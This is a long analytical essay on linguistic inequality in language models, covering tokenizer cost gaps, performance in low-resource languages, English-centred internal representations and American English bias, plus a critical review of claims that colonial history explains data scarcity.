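Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied 22 languages in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* and found that speakers of the languages that tokenizers split into the most pieces tended to pay more and get worse results.

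Newer tokenizers have greatly reduced the difference for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into Indian languages. The table shows each language's token count as a multiple of the English count. Sarvam is an Indian AI company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
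|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Odia, which more than 35 million people in eastern India speak, needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali on OpenAI's newer tokenizer. Both scripts take three bytes per character, so the encoding cannot explain the difference. Sarvam's tokenizer handles Odia almost as compactly as Hindi, which suggests that the text used to build OpenAI's tokenizer contained very little Odia.

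The average English sentence in this collection has 26 tokens on the GPT-4o tokenizer. The next table shows the price of processing that sentence. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. The last row uses a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| | English | Hindi | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the average sentence | 26 | 41 | 131 | 358 |
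| Reading a million such sentences | $33 | $51 | $163 | $447 |
| Writing a million such sentences | $261 | $410 | $1,307 | $3,580 |
| Sentences that fit in the context window | 4,906 | 3,125 | 979 | 358 |

These sums matter little to someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but they add up for a company or ministry that wants to answer thousands of people in Odia. Such an organisation can save more by choosing a cheaper model than by switching to English, because prices differ more between models than between languages. Arimbur and colleagues calculate that a customer-service bot working in English would cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's largest model.

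The figures for Amharic look worse than those for Odia. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 8.97 tokens per Amharic word and 1.22 per English word, and treated the ratio, 7.4, as the difference in cost. By the same reckoning, the context window holds only 13.6 percent as much Amharic as English. But Amharic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to the neighbouring word, so it usually needs fewer words than English to express the same content. The true difference in cost is therefore probably smaller, though still large.

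Developers can reduce the number of tokens a language needs per word. Google's Gemma 4 uses 3.04 tokens per Amharic word. For languages in Ethiopic script, the number fell from 9.3 to 3.2 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, when Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on much more text in languages other than English. Text in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, still needs almost nine times as many tokens per word as English on most tokenizers.

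Writing South Asian languages in Latin letters used to greatly reduce the number of tokens they needed. Arimbur and colleagues compared text in twelve of these languages with romanised versions of the same text. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the romanised version needed only a quarter to a half as many tokens, so a developer had a financial reason to prefer Hindi in Latin letters. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions needed about the same number in most of these languages. But Mizo, a language of north-east India that uses Latin letters, still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the study.

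Even French news needed 31 to 58 percent more tokens than the English original on the seven tokenizers from 2026 that Serval compared. The French translations were 18 percent longer in characters, which explains part of the difference. Chinese ranged from 5 percent fewer tokens than English, on the tokenizer of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to 40 percent more. It needed fewer tokens than French on six of the seven tokenizers.

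That result fits poorly with the idea that tokenizers favour the languages of former empires. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) argues for a version of that idea and found that the number of tokens per character varies 31.7-fold across 45 scripts. But counting by character exaggerates the differences between scripts, as counting by byte does, and Fukui calls the statistical evidence for a link to empire only suggestive. A company's choice of sample and vocabulary size explains much of the variation more directly.

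### How well models work in each language

Needing more tokens does not seem to be the main reason a model does badly in a language. Somide compared GPT-4o's average score on three tests in 15 African languages with the number of tokens per word and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic needed by far the most tokens per word but scored 59 percent. Wolof, which needed relatively few, scored 37 percent, while Swahili, which needed nearly the same number as Wolof, scored 74 percent. However, Lundin and colleagues, whom Serval cites, found lower accuracy in African languages that need more tokens. Somide's comparison covered 15 languages, only one of them in a non-Latin script, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

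Language models' scores in languages other than English have risen quickly. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results on a multiple-choice science test that researchers had translated into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80.3 percent of the questions correctly in English and 6.1 percent in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 percent in English and 42.7 percent in Amharic. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must often have failed to produce a usable answer in Amharic.

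The leading models of 2026 have little room left to improve on exam questions in widely written languages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, lists average scores of 93.2 percent on Global MMLU, 92.9 percent on MILU and 90.5 percent on INCLUDE, according to a commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. Global MMLU consists mainly of translated American exam questions. MILU's questions come from exams in India, and INCLUDE's come from local exams in 44 languages.

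A test translated from English measures how well a model discusses American subjects in other languages. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues examined the original English questions and judged that 28 percent required knowledge specific to a culture. Of the questions that required knowledge of geography, 85 percent concerned North America or Europe. A model could know nothing about Nigerian law or Bengali poetry and still do well on the test in Yoruba or Bengali. The Anthropic scores are reassuring on this point, since the model did nearly as well on local exams as on translated ones. But a test built from local exams can include only languages that have written exams, which excludes most of the languages with the least text.

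Translation shows the remaining gap more clearly. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released up to June 2026 in 30 languages. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back. Three AI judges then scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the original meaning survived. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists.

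On the 50 hardest sentences, with scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the models averaged 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. A score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the judges' original scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

These scores closely follow the amount of text. Across the 29 languages other than English, a language's average score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. German has about 60,000 times Fijian's share, and comparing their scores suggests a gain of roughly 0.12 for every tenfold increase in text, so doubling the text in a language would make little visible difference. Maltese scored 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of the 30 languages. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its status as an official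 language of the European Union, which brings investment and carefully translated documents.

The gap is smaller in newer models. Between the study's earliest and latest models, the average score for the ten languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the low-resource group, or almost 4 on the judges' scale, where 4 means only a minor loss. High-resource languages had less room to improve, which partly explains the narrowing.

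The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated text through sequences of several languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones. OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 79.0 to 27.8. People working in a small language who can afford only a free model therefore have a much worse tool than the leading scores suggest.

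Models are also less reliable as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, when the task is not in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compared English with ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts in English, and 73.6 percent in the other languages. The gap widened from 9.1 to 17.5 percentage points when only tasks solved in all three attempts counted. The model can often do a task in the other languages, but a user who tries only once is less likely to succeed than in English. Some of the gap may come from faults in the translated tasks.

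A model can also score well on translation without knowing a language's rules. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write sentences that test points of grammar absent from English, such as the vowel harmony of Finnish suffixes, and kept the sentences that had fooled several models. Most of the 53 models did no better than chance at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, and they accepted incorrect sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. The best models did very well on ordinary errors, so the weakness is in difficult cases. It could still matter to a publisher that uses a model to check Finnish or Polish texts.

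### English inside the model

A model may handle other languages partly through English. It processes text in layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. The model converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the same conversion after each earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

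The 2024 paper "Do Llamas Work in English?" tested Llama 2, whose training data was about 90 percent English, on tasks that did not involve English. One was to translate a French word such as *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese. Predictions read from the model's early layers made little sense. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" had a higher probability than the Chinese 花, and only in the last layers did the Chinese word overtake it.

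Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model saw so much English. Their findings do not prove that the model translates everything into English and back. Their method can also mislead, since it was designed for the last layer and forces the numbers from earlier layers into words.

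Later studies found similar patterns by other methods. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested several newer models on whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The models passed through English-like representations mainly for nouns, verbs and other words that carry a lot of meaning. The researchers also changed the models' output by adding numbers to the middle layers, which worked better when the numbers came from English text, even if the model was writing in another language.

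The pattern depends on the training data. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a version trained further on Japanese and a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English. The other two models used both Japanese and English in their middle layers. English has its special role because developers trained the models on so much of it, and they could give that role to another language by changing the training data.

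Larger models may also rely more on representations shared between languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active in all three languages, while separate features were involved in processing the question and selecting the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. English still had some advantage, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

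### What other languages gain from English text

The main argument that the mass of English text also helps speakers of other languages is based on these shared representations. Through cross-lingual transfer, Hindi speakers can benefit from information about photosynthesis or contract law that is in English text but missing from the Hindi web, so removing the English text would give them a worse model.

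A common way to measure the effect of this imbalance is to train a model on a task in English only and test it in other languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal et al., 2020) reports such a test of XLM-R, a model that had already been trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. *AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager et al., 2022) reports the same kind of test in ten indigenous languages of the Americas, which had little or no text in XLM-R's original training data.

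| Language of the test | Correct after training on English examples (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 89 |
| German | 84 |
| Hindi | 77 |
| Swahili | 74 |
| Ten indigenous languages of the Americas (average) | 38 |

Swahili speakers got most of the benefit of the English examples without anyone writing examples in Swahili, but speakers of the indigenous languages got almost none. Transfer seems to need enough text in the second language for the model to connect its words with English words. Ebrahimi and colleagues raised the average to 49 percent by machine-translating the English examples into each indigenous language and training on the translations, even though the translations were poor.

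Transfer also helps a model learn the language itself, within limits. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models on text in over 250 languages. For low-resource languages, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33 percent more text in the language itself. The benefit was greatest when the added languages had similar grammar, and too much added text made the results worse. High-resource languages did consistently worse in multilingual models.

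These models were tiny by present standards. The *ATLAS* experiments, which included much larger models, found that English, French and Spanish were among the most helpful languages to add to the training data for many others. Languages that share a script or a family helped each other most. English may help partly because its text is so plentiful and varied. If so, a similar amount of Hindi might help Bengali or Nepali more than English does. Nobody can test that at full scale, because that much Hindi text does not exist.

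English data help German and Hindi a great deal, Swahili considerably, and Quechua or Guarani much less, so the languages that most need help from English tend to get the least.

### American English and American answers

English speakers do not all benefit equally either. American spellings lead in training collections, and Nayeem and Rafiei also found American forms in 76 percent of cases across 21 datasets for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. American forms led in all 21 datasets.

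The preference for American English also appears in the models' tokenizers. Across nine tokenizers, British vocabulary needed 13 to 19 percent more tokens per word than its American equivalents, while spelling differences changed the count by no more than about 5 percent. Some developers have also adopted tokenizers from American companies. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits every word in the test exactly as GPT-4 does.

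Nayeem and Rafiei then compared pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in whether one form was British or American. All ten models tested had a higher loss on the British sentences, meaning they assigned them lower probability. In all five model families, the difference was larger after post-training. Post-training may have strengthened the preference for American forms, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

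When the researchers asked ten models to answer questions in "English", between 66 and 79 percent of the answers were closer to American than to British usage. Asking for British English helped, but often only partly:

| Model | "English", encyclopedic questions | "British English", encyclopedic questions | "English", informal questions | "British English", informal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
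| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 51 | 75 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |

Each figure is the percentage of answers that a program classified as American. The program compares how often short phrases appear in American and British books, and it classified about 93 percent of news articles correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may follow the instruction better.

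The practical harm to British users is slight. But a model that changes a Lagos student's "colour" to "color" is applying American spelling in Nigeria, which got its English from Britain.

Language models' answers also lean towards the values of some countries more than others. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The questions came from international values surveys and covered subjects such as religion, trust and respect for authority. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

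The amount of English in the training data cannot be the whole reason, because the models' answers are also close to the values of Sweden and the Netherlands, which contribute little of the text. The people who rate answers during post-training, and the instructions companies give them, probably matter too. Telling the three newest models to answer like a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values in 71 to 81 percent of cases, but most users are unlikely to think of doing this.

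These preferences can affect what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts in English about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its suggestions to the Indian participants included pizza and Christmas. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' and their descriptions of Indian customs less detailed. The Indian participants also saved less time than the Americans did, partly because they had to correct more of the suggestions.

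## Does colonial history predict which languages lack data?

Guarani, Quechua and Fijian, which today's language models translate especially badly, all come from places that Europeans once ruled, as do many other languages with little text. But former colonies also tend to be poorer than the countries that ruled them, and fewer of their people are online. Mostly the same languages would lack data even if poverty were the only cause. A study of the colonial link therefore has to show that colonial history predicts gaps in data that wealth does not.

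### Status, software and money

The earlier studies examined which languages had any digital presence. *Digital Language Death* (Kornai, 2013) trained a statistical classifier on clear examples of languages that people did or did not use online, then applied it to 8,426 languages. About 170 were in digital use or on their way to it, another 140 were borderline, and over 96 percent were what Kornai called digitally dead. The best predictor was a language's offline status, meaning whether children learned it and whether schools and governments used it. Archives held some material on nearly every registered language, but this made almost no difference to whether people used the language online.

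Kornai's cases show that a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has online. Mandinka, in West Africa, had 1.35 million speakers, but fewer than 1 percent of them could read it, and a trial Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers. Norway has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. About seven people use Bokmål for every one who uses Nynorsk, but Kornai found 62 words of Bokmål for every word of Nynorsk under Norway's national domain. Norwegians are rich and their government publishes in both, so he attributes the gap to prestige. Bokmål grew out of the Danish that Norwegians wrote under Danish rule, which ended in 1814, so foreign rule may have had a lasting effect even in a rich country.

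Simons, Thomas and White (2022), in *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale*, measured how well software supports each language, which can differ from how much people write in it. They collected the lists of supported languages from 143 digital tools, including keyboards, spell-checkers, translation programs and voice assistants. Of 7,829 languages, 33 had very strong support and 3,996 had none. Latin ranked 80th, while Aimaq, which nearly two million people speak, mostly in Afghanistan, had no support. The tools included Bible websites, so a missionary translation could be enough to move a language out of the group with no support.

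Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, tried to predict how many research papers dealt with each language from either the number of people who use it or those people's approximate combined GDP. The predictions based on GDP had much smaller errors. The two measures are closely related, since languages with more speakers usually have a larger combined GDP, and Blasi and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

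They also proposed a measure of how well a technology serves the world:

M = Σ dᵢuᵢ, with dᵢ = nᵢ^τ ÷ Σ nⱼ^τ

Here uᵢ is the quality of the technology in language i, from 0 to 1, and nᵢ is the number of speakers. M weights every person equally when τ = 1 and every language equally when τ = 0. Suppose one language has 90 million speakers and a quality of 1, and another has 10 million and a quality of 0.2. Then M is 0.92 for τ = 1, 0.8 for τ = 0.5, and 0.6 for τ = 0.

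At an intermediate value of τ, the languages most in need of work included Amharic, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba, which come from places with very different colonial histories. Britain ruled most speakers of Bengali and Yoruba. Italy occupied Ethiopia, where Amharic is spoken, only from 1936 to 1941, and no European power colonised Thailand.

### The "Invisible Giants"

In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Saurabh Khanna and Xinxu Li argue that the pattern is colonial. They gave each of 7,613 languages two scores. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with an expert rating of how secure the language is offline. Digitality combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and a catalogue of language archives. The two scores produce four groups:

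| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33 |
| Digital Echoes | low | high | 6 |
| Fading Voices | low | low | 36 |
| Invisible Giants | high | low | 27 |

The shares add up to 102 percent. Ordinary rounding could produce that total only if all four exact figures ended in .5, which is impossible with 7,613 languages. Khanna and Li also count about 2,700 Fading Voices and 2,000 Invisible Giants, or about 35.5 and 26.3 percent of the languages, so they may have rounded every share up.

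A larger problem is how they drew the boundaries between groups. They report splitting both scores at the median, so half of the languages should have high vitality and half should have high digitality. But 60 percent have high vitality (Strongholds and Invisible Giants combined), and only 39 percent have high digitality. Ties could explain the 39 percent, since many languages have no digital presence, but they would not normally explain the 60 percent.

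A true median split without ties would also produce equal numbers of Invisible Giants and Digital Echoes, whatever the data, because the high-vitality half consists of Strongholds and Invisible Giants, and the equally large high-digitality half consists of Strongholds and Digital Echoes. Khanna and Li describe their charts as having dividing lines at zero, the average of a standardised score, so they probably split the languages there. If so, the contrast between 27 and 6 percent depends heavily on the choice of boundary.

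The Invisible Giants are described as languages with millions of speakers, but this cannot be true of all the roughly 2,000 languages in the category. According to Ethnologue's *What are the top 200 most spoken languages?* (2026), over 88 percent of people have one of the 200 largest languages as their mother tongue. That leaves about a billion people for all other languages. Even if all 200 were Invisible Giants, the other 1,800 in the category would need 1.8 billion speakers to have one million each.

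TransAnatolie Tours' *Summary by language size* reproduces an older table from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, in which 347 languages had at least a million speakers. Only 6 percent of the world's people spoke the other 95 percent of languages, so a language a little above the middle of the ranking may have only thousands of speakers. It could count as an Invisible Giant if all the children in a few villages learn it. Khanna and Li say elsewhere that the 2,000 languages collectively have millions of speakers, which is certainly true but much less striking.

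The total of 7,613 "living" languages also looks wrong. Ethnologue lists 7,159 living languages and 454 others that are apparently extinct, which add up to 7,613.

Khanna and Li also do not measure the effect of colonial rule separately. They have no variable for who ruled a territory, for how long, or what its schools taught, and they run no regression. They map the languages, find much of Africa under-represented online and much of Europe over-represented, and interpret the difference as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. They write that exclusion is orders of magnitude higher in formerly colonised regions than in Europe, but give no rates. They also credit Europe's lead largely to long-term investment by its institutions, which rich countries could have made with or without colonies. Their data do support the more modest finding that a language can be secure offline and almost absent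 online.

### Empires and writing systems

Fukui went further by including a measure of imperial intervention in a study of 300 writing systems. Only 29 have full digital support, which Fukui defines as Unicode encoding, a place in tokenizer vocabularies, text recognition, machine translation and keyboards on all major operating systems. The other 90.3 percent lack at least one of these, but 142 of the 300 are no longer in use, and the collection also includes Japanese family crests, Morse code and Chinese knotted cords.

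Fukui reports that 60 of 158 living scripts lack complete support. This contradicts the first figure, because if only 29 scripts have full support, at least 129 living scripts must lack it. The 60 seem to be the scripts without Unicode letters or without a place in tokenizer vocabularies, which is a much looser test of support.

Fukui then used 45 scripts with comparable texts to ask whether imperial intervention predicts how many tokens a script needs. With speaker numbers and the amount of web text in the calculation, intervention had no detectable effect of its own (−0.22, p = 0.39). Fukui proposes that it worked indirectly, in three steps:

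1. More imperial intervention goes with fewer speakers today (−0.68).
2. More speakers go with more web text (1.08).
3. More web text goes with fewer tokens (−0.40), because tokenizers learn their vocabulary from frequent text.

Multiplying the three gives the indirect effect:

−0.68 × 1.08 × −0.40 ≈ 0.29

Scripts that underwent more intervention tend to need more tokens. On this account, AI companies could disadvantage these scripts without intending to, simply by training their tokenizers on the text that existed.

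These estimates are uncertain. The more cautious of Fukui's two confidence intervals for the indirect effect runs from −0.04 to 0.67, which includes zero. Leaving out only Coptic lowers the estimate to 0.20, and leaving out only Grantha, an old script of southern India, raises it to 0.47. Fukui also has not shown that the direct effect is zero, because with 45 scripts, a p-value of 0.39 is compatible with direct effects from roughly −0.7 to 0.3.

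Fukui checked whether national income or human development could explain the results, but only for the link between web text and tokens. Controlling for income changed that coefficient from −0.40 to −0.36. The historical argument depends more on the link between intervention and speaker numbers, where the comparison is partly circular. Latin, Arabic and Chinese characters have many users because empires spread them, so the scripts of peoples subjected to imperial intervention will have fewer users by comparison even if no community lost any speakers.

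Counts of a language's speakers can overstate how many people use a particular script. Fukui says Adlam, an alphabet for Fula, has 40 million users, but that is closer to the number of people who speak Fula, many of whom write it in Latin or Arabic letters or not at all. Adlam's inventors created it in the 1980s, long after Guinea's independence, so colonial suppression of the script cannot explain its poor support.

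Fukui's study provides little evidence about English because it counts all languages written in the Latin script, including English, Icelandic, Swahili and Yoruba, as one well-supported writing system. It also covers the Spanish and Japanese empires and does not analyze British rule separately.

In a separate experiment, Fukui asked four language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each script. On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four gave the same answer, contradicting Fukui's database. In 75 of these cases, the models answered that people used the script for religion. Fukui concludes that all four had learned from the same web text to treat unfamiliar scripts as ancient and sacred.

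That is plausible, but some of the errors are probably in the database rather than the models. It lists Arabic and hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, as having no diacritics, although both use small marks to change a letter's sound. It lists the Mongolian script as not religious, although Fukui acknowledges that people copied many Buddhist texts in it. Even the models' genuine errors show only that they share a source of mistakes, since writers in uncolonised countries could have produced the same stereotypes.

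### What else could produce the same map

The World Bank notes that languages of rich countries are well represented online, while those of poorer countries are under-represented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Income affects how many people own a computer and how much a company can earn from a spell-checker. But income's effect is hard to isolate. Occhini and colleagues found that internet use, education and a country's Human Development Index vary together so closely across languages that one statistical component captures much of all three. That component helped predict how many AI models a language had, even after accounting for existing data and tools.

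Having a Bible translation also strongly predicted how many models a language had, so missionary work under colonial rule may have helped some languages.

State support also matters. With few exceptions, the 116 languages with the most models are official languages of states or international bodies. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, and Wu Chinese, with about 80 million, had ten models each. Their speakers do their formal writing in the language their government uses, which is English in Nigeria and Mandarin in China. The result is much the same even though Nigeria inherited English from British rule and China chose Mandarin itself.

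Laitin and Ramachandran found that countries whose major languages had their own written tradition were more likely to make one of them official after independence. Languages with such a tradition also started with more books, dictionaries and trained writers, so a researcher who compared countries that kept English with countries that dropped it could mistake the effect of an older literature for the effect of colonial policy.

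### Particular languages

Khanna and Li open by contrasting Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large digital presence, with Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and a minimal one. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) also cites Javanese as a widely spoken language for which nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled datasets. But both Iceland and Java were under European rule into the twentieth century, Iceland under Denmark and Java under the Netherlands. Icelanders are much richer and are schooled in Icelandic. Javanese children learn to read and write mainly in Indonesian, which Indonesia chose as its national language after independence. As a result, Indonesian replaced Javanese in much formal writing, and English played little part in that change.

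Iceland is wealthy, but a 2012 assessment cited in *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) found that Icelandic, like Estonian and Maltese, had hardly any technological support. Of the three countries, only Malta had been a British colony. All three languages have few speakers, which is a likelier reason for the lack of support than British rule.

A large language can lack data without colonial rule, and Amharic is the strongest example. It has been written for centuries and was the language of the Ethiopian state, and Italy's occupation was too short to replace it. Yet it is a low-resource language. Ethiopia is poor, relatively few of its people are online, and its secondary schools and universities teach in English.

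Hindi and Bengali fit the colonial explanation better. Britain ruled the speakers of both and built universities that taught in English, and both languages have far less text than one would expect from their hundreds of millions of speakers. But they fit an explanation based on poverty equally well. Bangladesh made Bengali its state language after independence in 1971, while India's central government uses Hindi and English. Yet Joshi and colleagues (2020) placed Hindi in class 4 and Bengali one class lower, so becoming a state language did not lift Bengali above Hindi. Language policy may still have had an effect that this comparison does not show, because Hindi has more speakers and many Bengali speakers live in India.

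Swahili allows a comparison between Tanzania and Kenya, both former British territories. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems served speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania about 10 percent worse than those in Kenya, even though Tanzania has promoted the language more strongly. Kenya is the richer country, which fits their emphasis on money. But the test used spoken questions, so the gap may come from how well the software recognised different accents. The test also did not measure how much Swahili each country has written.

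### How to separate colonial policy from wealth

A first attempt could be a regression across languages:

log T = a + b log N + cW + dC

where T is the amount of text in a language, N the number of its speakers who can read and are online, W their average income, and C a measure of colonial language policy, such as the share of school years that colonial schools taught in English. The coefficient d would show whether the policy still predicts the amount of text among languages with equally many readers online and equally high incomes.

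Even a good estimate of d would not measure the total effect of colonial rule. If colonial rule made a country poorer or kept people illiterate, that harm would show up in W and N, and holding them constant would remove it from d. If the researcher left W and N out, d would also include the effects of poverty and illiteracy that colonialism did not cause. A researcher can still use the equation to test whether language policy has an effect beyond that of wealth.

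A comparison within one language would be more convincing. British officials in northern Nigeria used Hausa in primary schools and local administration, while French schools across the border in Niger taught in French. A researcher could compare Hausa speakers of similar age, education and income in the two countries and measure how much of their online writing is in Hausa. The language and script would be the same, so neither could explain a difference. But Nigeria and Niger have had separate governments since 1960, which could also explain a difference. The study would also compare two colonial policies without showing what would have happened with no colonial rule.

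Comparing regions within Cameroon reduces the problem of separate governments, because since 1961 the country has combined areas that Britain and France once administered. However, the government cut off the internet in the English-speaking regions for about three months in 2017, which would complicate the comparison.

Rwanda's switch to English in schools in 2008 is the clearest test of whether schooling changes what people write. A researcher could repeat Laitin and Ramachandran's comparison of age groups in Rwanda and Burundi, but measure the share of people's public posts in English, French and Kinyarwanda (or Kirundi, its close relative in Burundi). Rwandans born a few years apart live in the same economy and use the same phones. If the younger ones write much more in English, and young Burundians show no similar shift, wealth is unlikely to be the reason.

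## The argument that language technology marginalises regional and indigenous languages

Colonial history could matter to language technology even if wealth explained most of the shortage of text. Since about 2020, some scholars have argued that researchers and companies treat speakers of smaller languages much as colonial officials and missionaries did, by collecting what they need, sorting it into their own categories and deciding what the speakers should get in return.

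### Coloniality and the research field

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use the idea of coloniality to argue that AI in general can reproduce colonial patterns of power in three ways. Automated decisions can extend existing discrimination, companies can exploit badly paid data labellers, and rules written by a few rich countries can take power away from everyone else. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain.

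If Mohamed and colleagues are right, the harms of AI should often fall along old colonial lines. Some do, since many of the people who label data live in former colonies. But low wages and weak laws would attract companies to a poor country whatever its history. One of the paper's cases of experimental testing also took place in New Orleans. Colonial schooling may have had a more specific effect, because a company that needs people to label English text will look for countries where many people can read it. Mohamed and colleagues say little about language, and they warn that their approach can reduce history to "West and the rest".

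Held and colleagues apply the idea to language technology. They think inequality would persist even if every researcher meant well, because it is built into the field's data, hardware and funding. The people who came online first wrote most of the early web. Researchers made labelled datasets from that text, and later researchers reused them because new datasets are expensive to make and bring little prestige. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA encouraged the researchers it funded to compete on shared tests, which helped make test scores the field's main measure of success. Good scores now also require expensive graphics processors, which speakers of languages with little data often lack.

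If this account is right, formerly colonised regions should have a smaller share of the work at each stage. To test this, Held and colleagues identified the authors' countries for about 58,000 papers published up to September 2022. Europe and the settler states that Britain founded, such as the United States and Australia, have about a fifth of internet users. Yet institutions in Western Europe and those states have published over 60 percent of the field's papers throughout its seven decades. The table compares papers from LREC, a conference on language datasets and testing, with papers that present new models or methods.

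| Authors' region | Dataset papers (%) | Model papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| South America | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Africa and South America have 16 percent of internet users, so their shares are tiny at both stages, and they shrink. However, the choice of conference may explain some of the difference. A European association runs LREC and had held it outside Europe only once, which may explain why 60 percent of its papers came from Europe and so few from China.

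Held and colleagues found no papers from Africa, South America or the Middle East in a third group, about putting systems into use. But that group had only 97 papers. If Africa and South America had kept their share of the model papers, on average fewer than one of the 97 would come from the two continents, so finding none is not evidence of a further decline. China and the United States produced over half of the papers that mention Nvidia's GPUs, but this mostly reflects how much the two countries publish. A paper that mentions the GPUs was only 23 percent more likely than any other to come from one of them.

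China's share is the hardest result to explain by colonial history. Foreign powers controlled parts of China for a century, yet the country now rivals the United States because it had the money and the researchers. The study also does not separate the effects of colonial history and income.

### Treating languages as data

Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist, spent about thirty years building software for endangered languages before he began to think that such work could harm their speakers. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020), he objects to technologists treating a language as data that they can separate from its speakers. He describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations in a little-known language. The scientist wanted a program to work out the rest unaided, and did not want the linguist's dictionary, transcriptions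 or knowledge. Researchers call this a "zero resource" setting, but Bird points out that every language now has at least a word list, and many have living experts.

Technologists often justify collecting such data by saying it will help save the language. Bird finds little evidence that 25 years of recording endangered languages has played a significant part in saving any. Similarly, Kornai found that archives made almost no difference to a language's use online.

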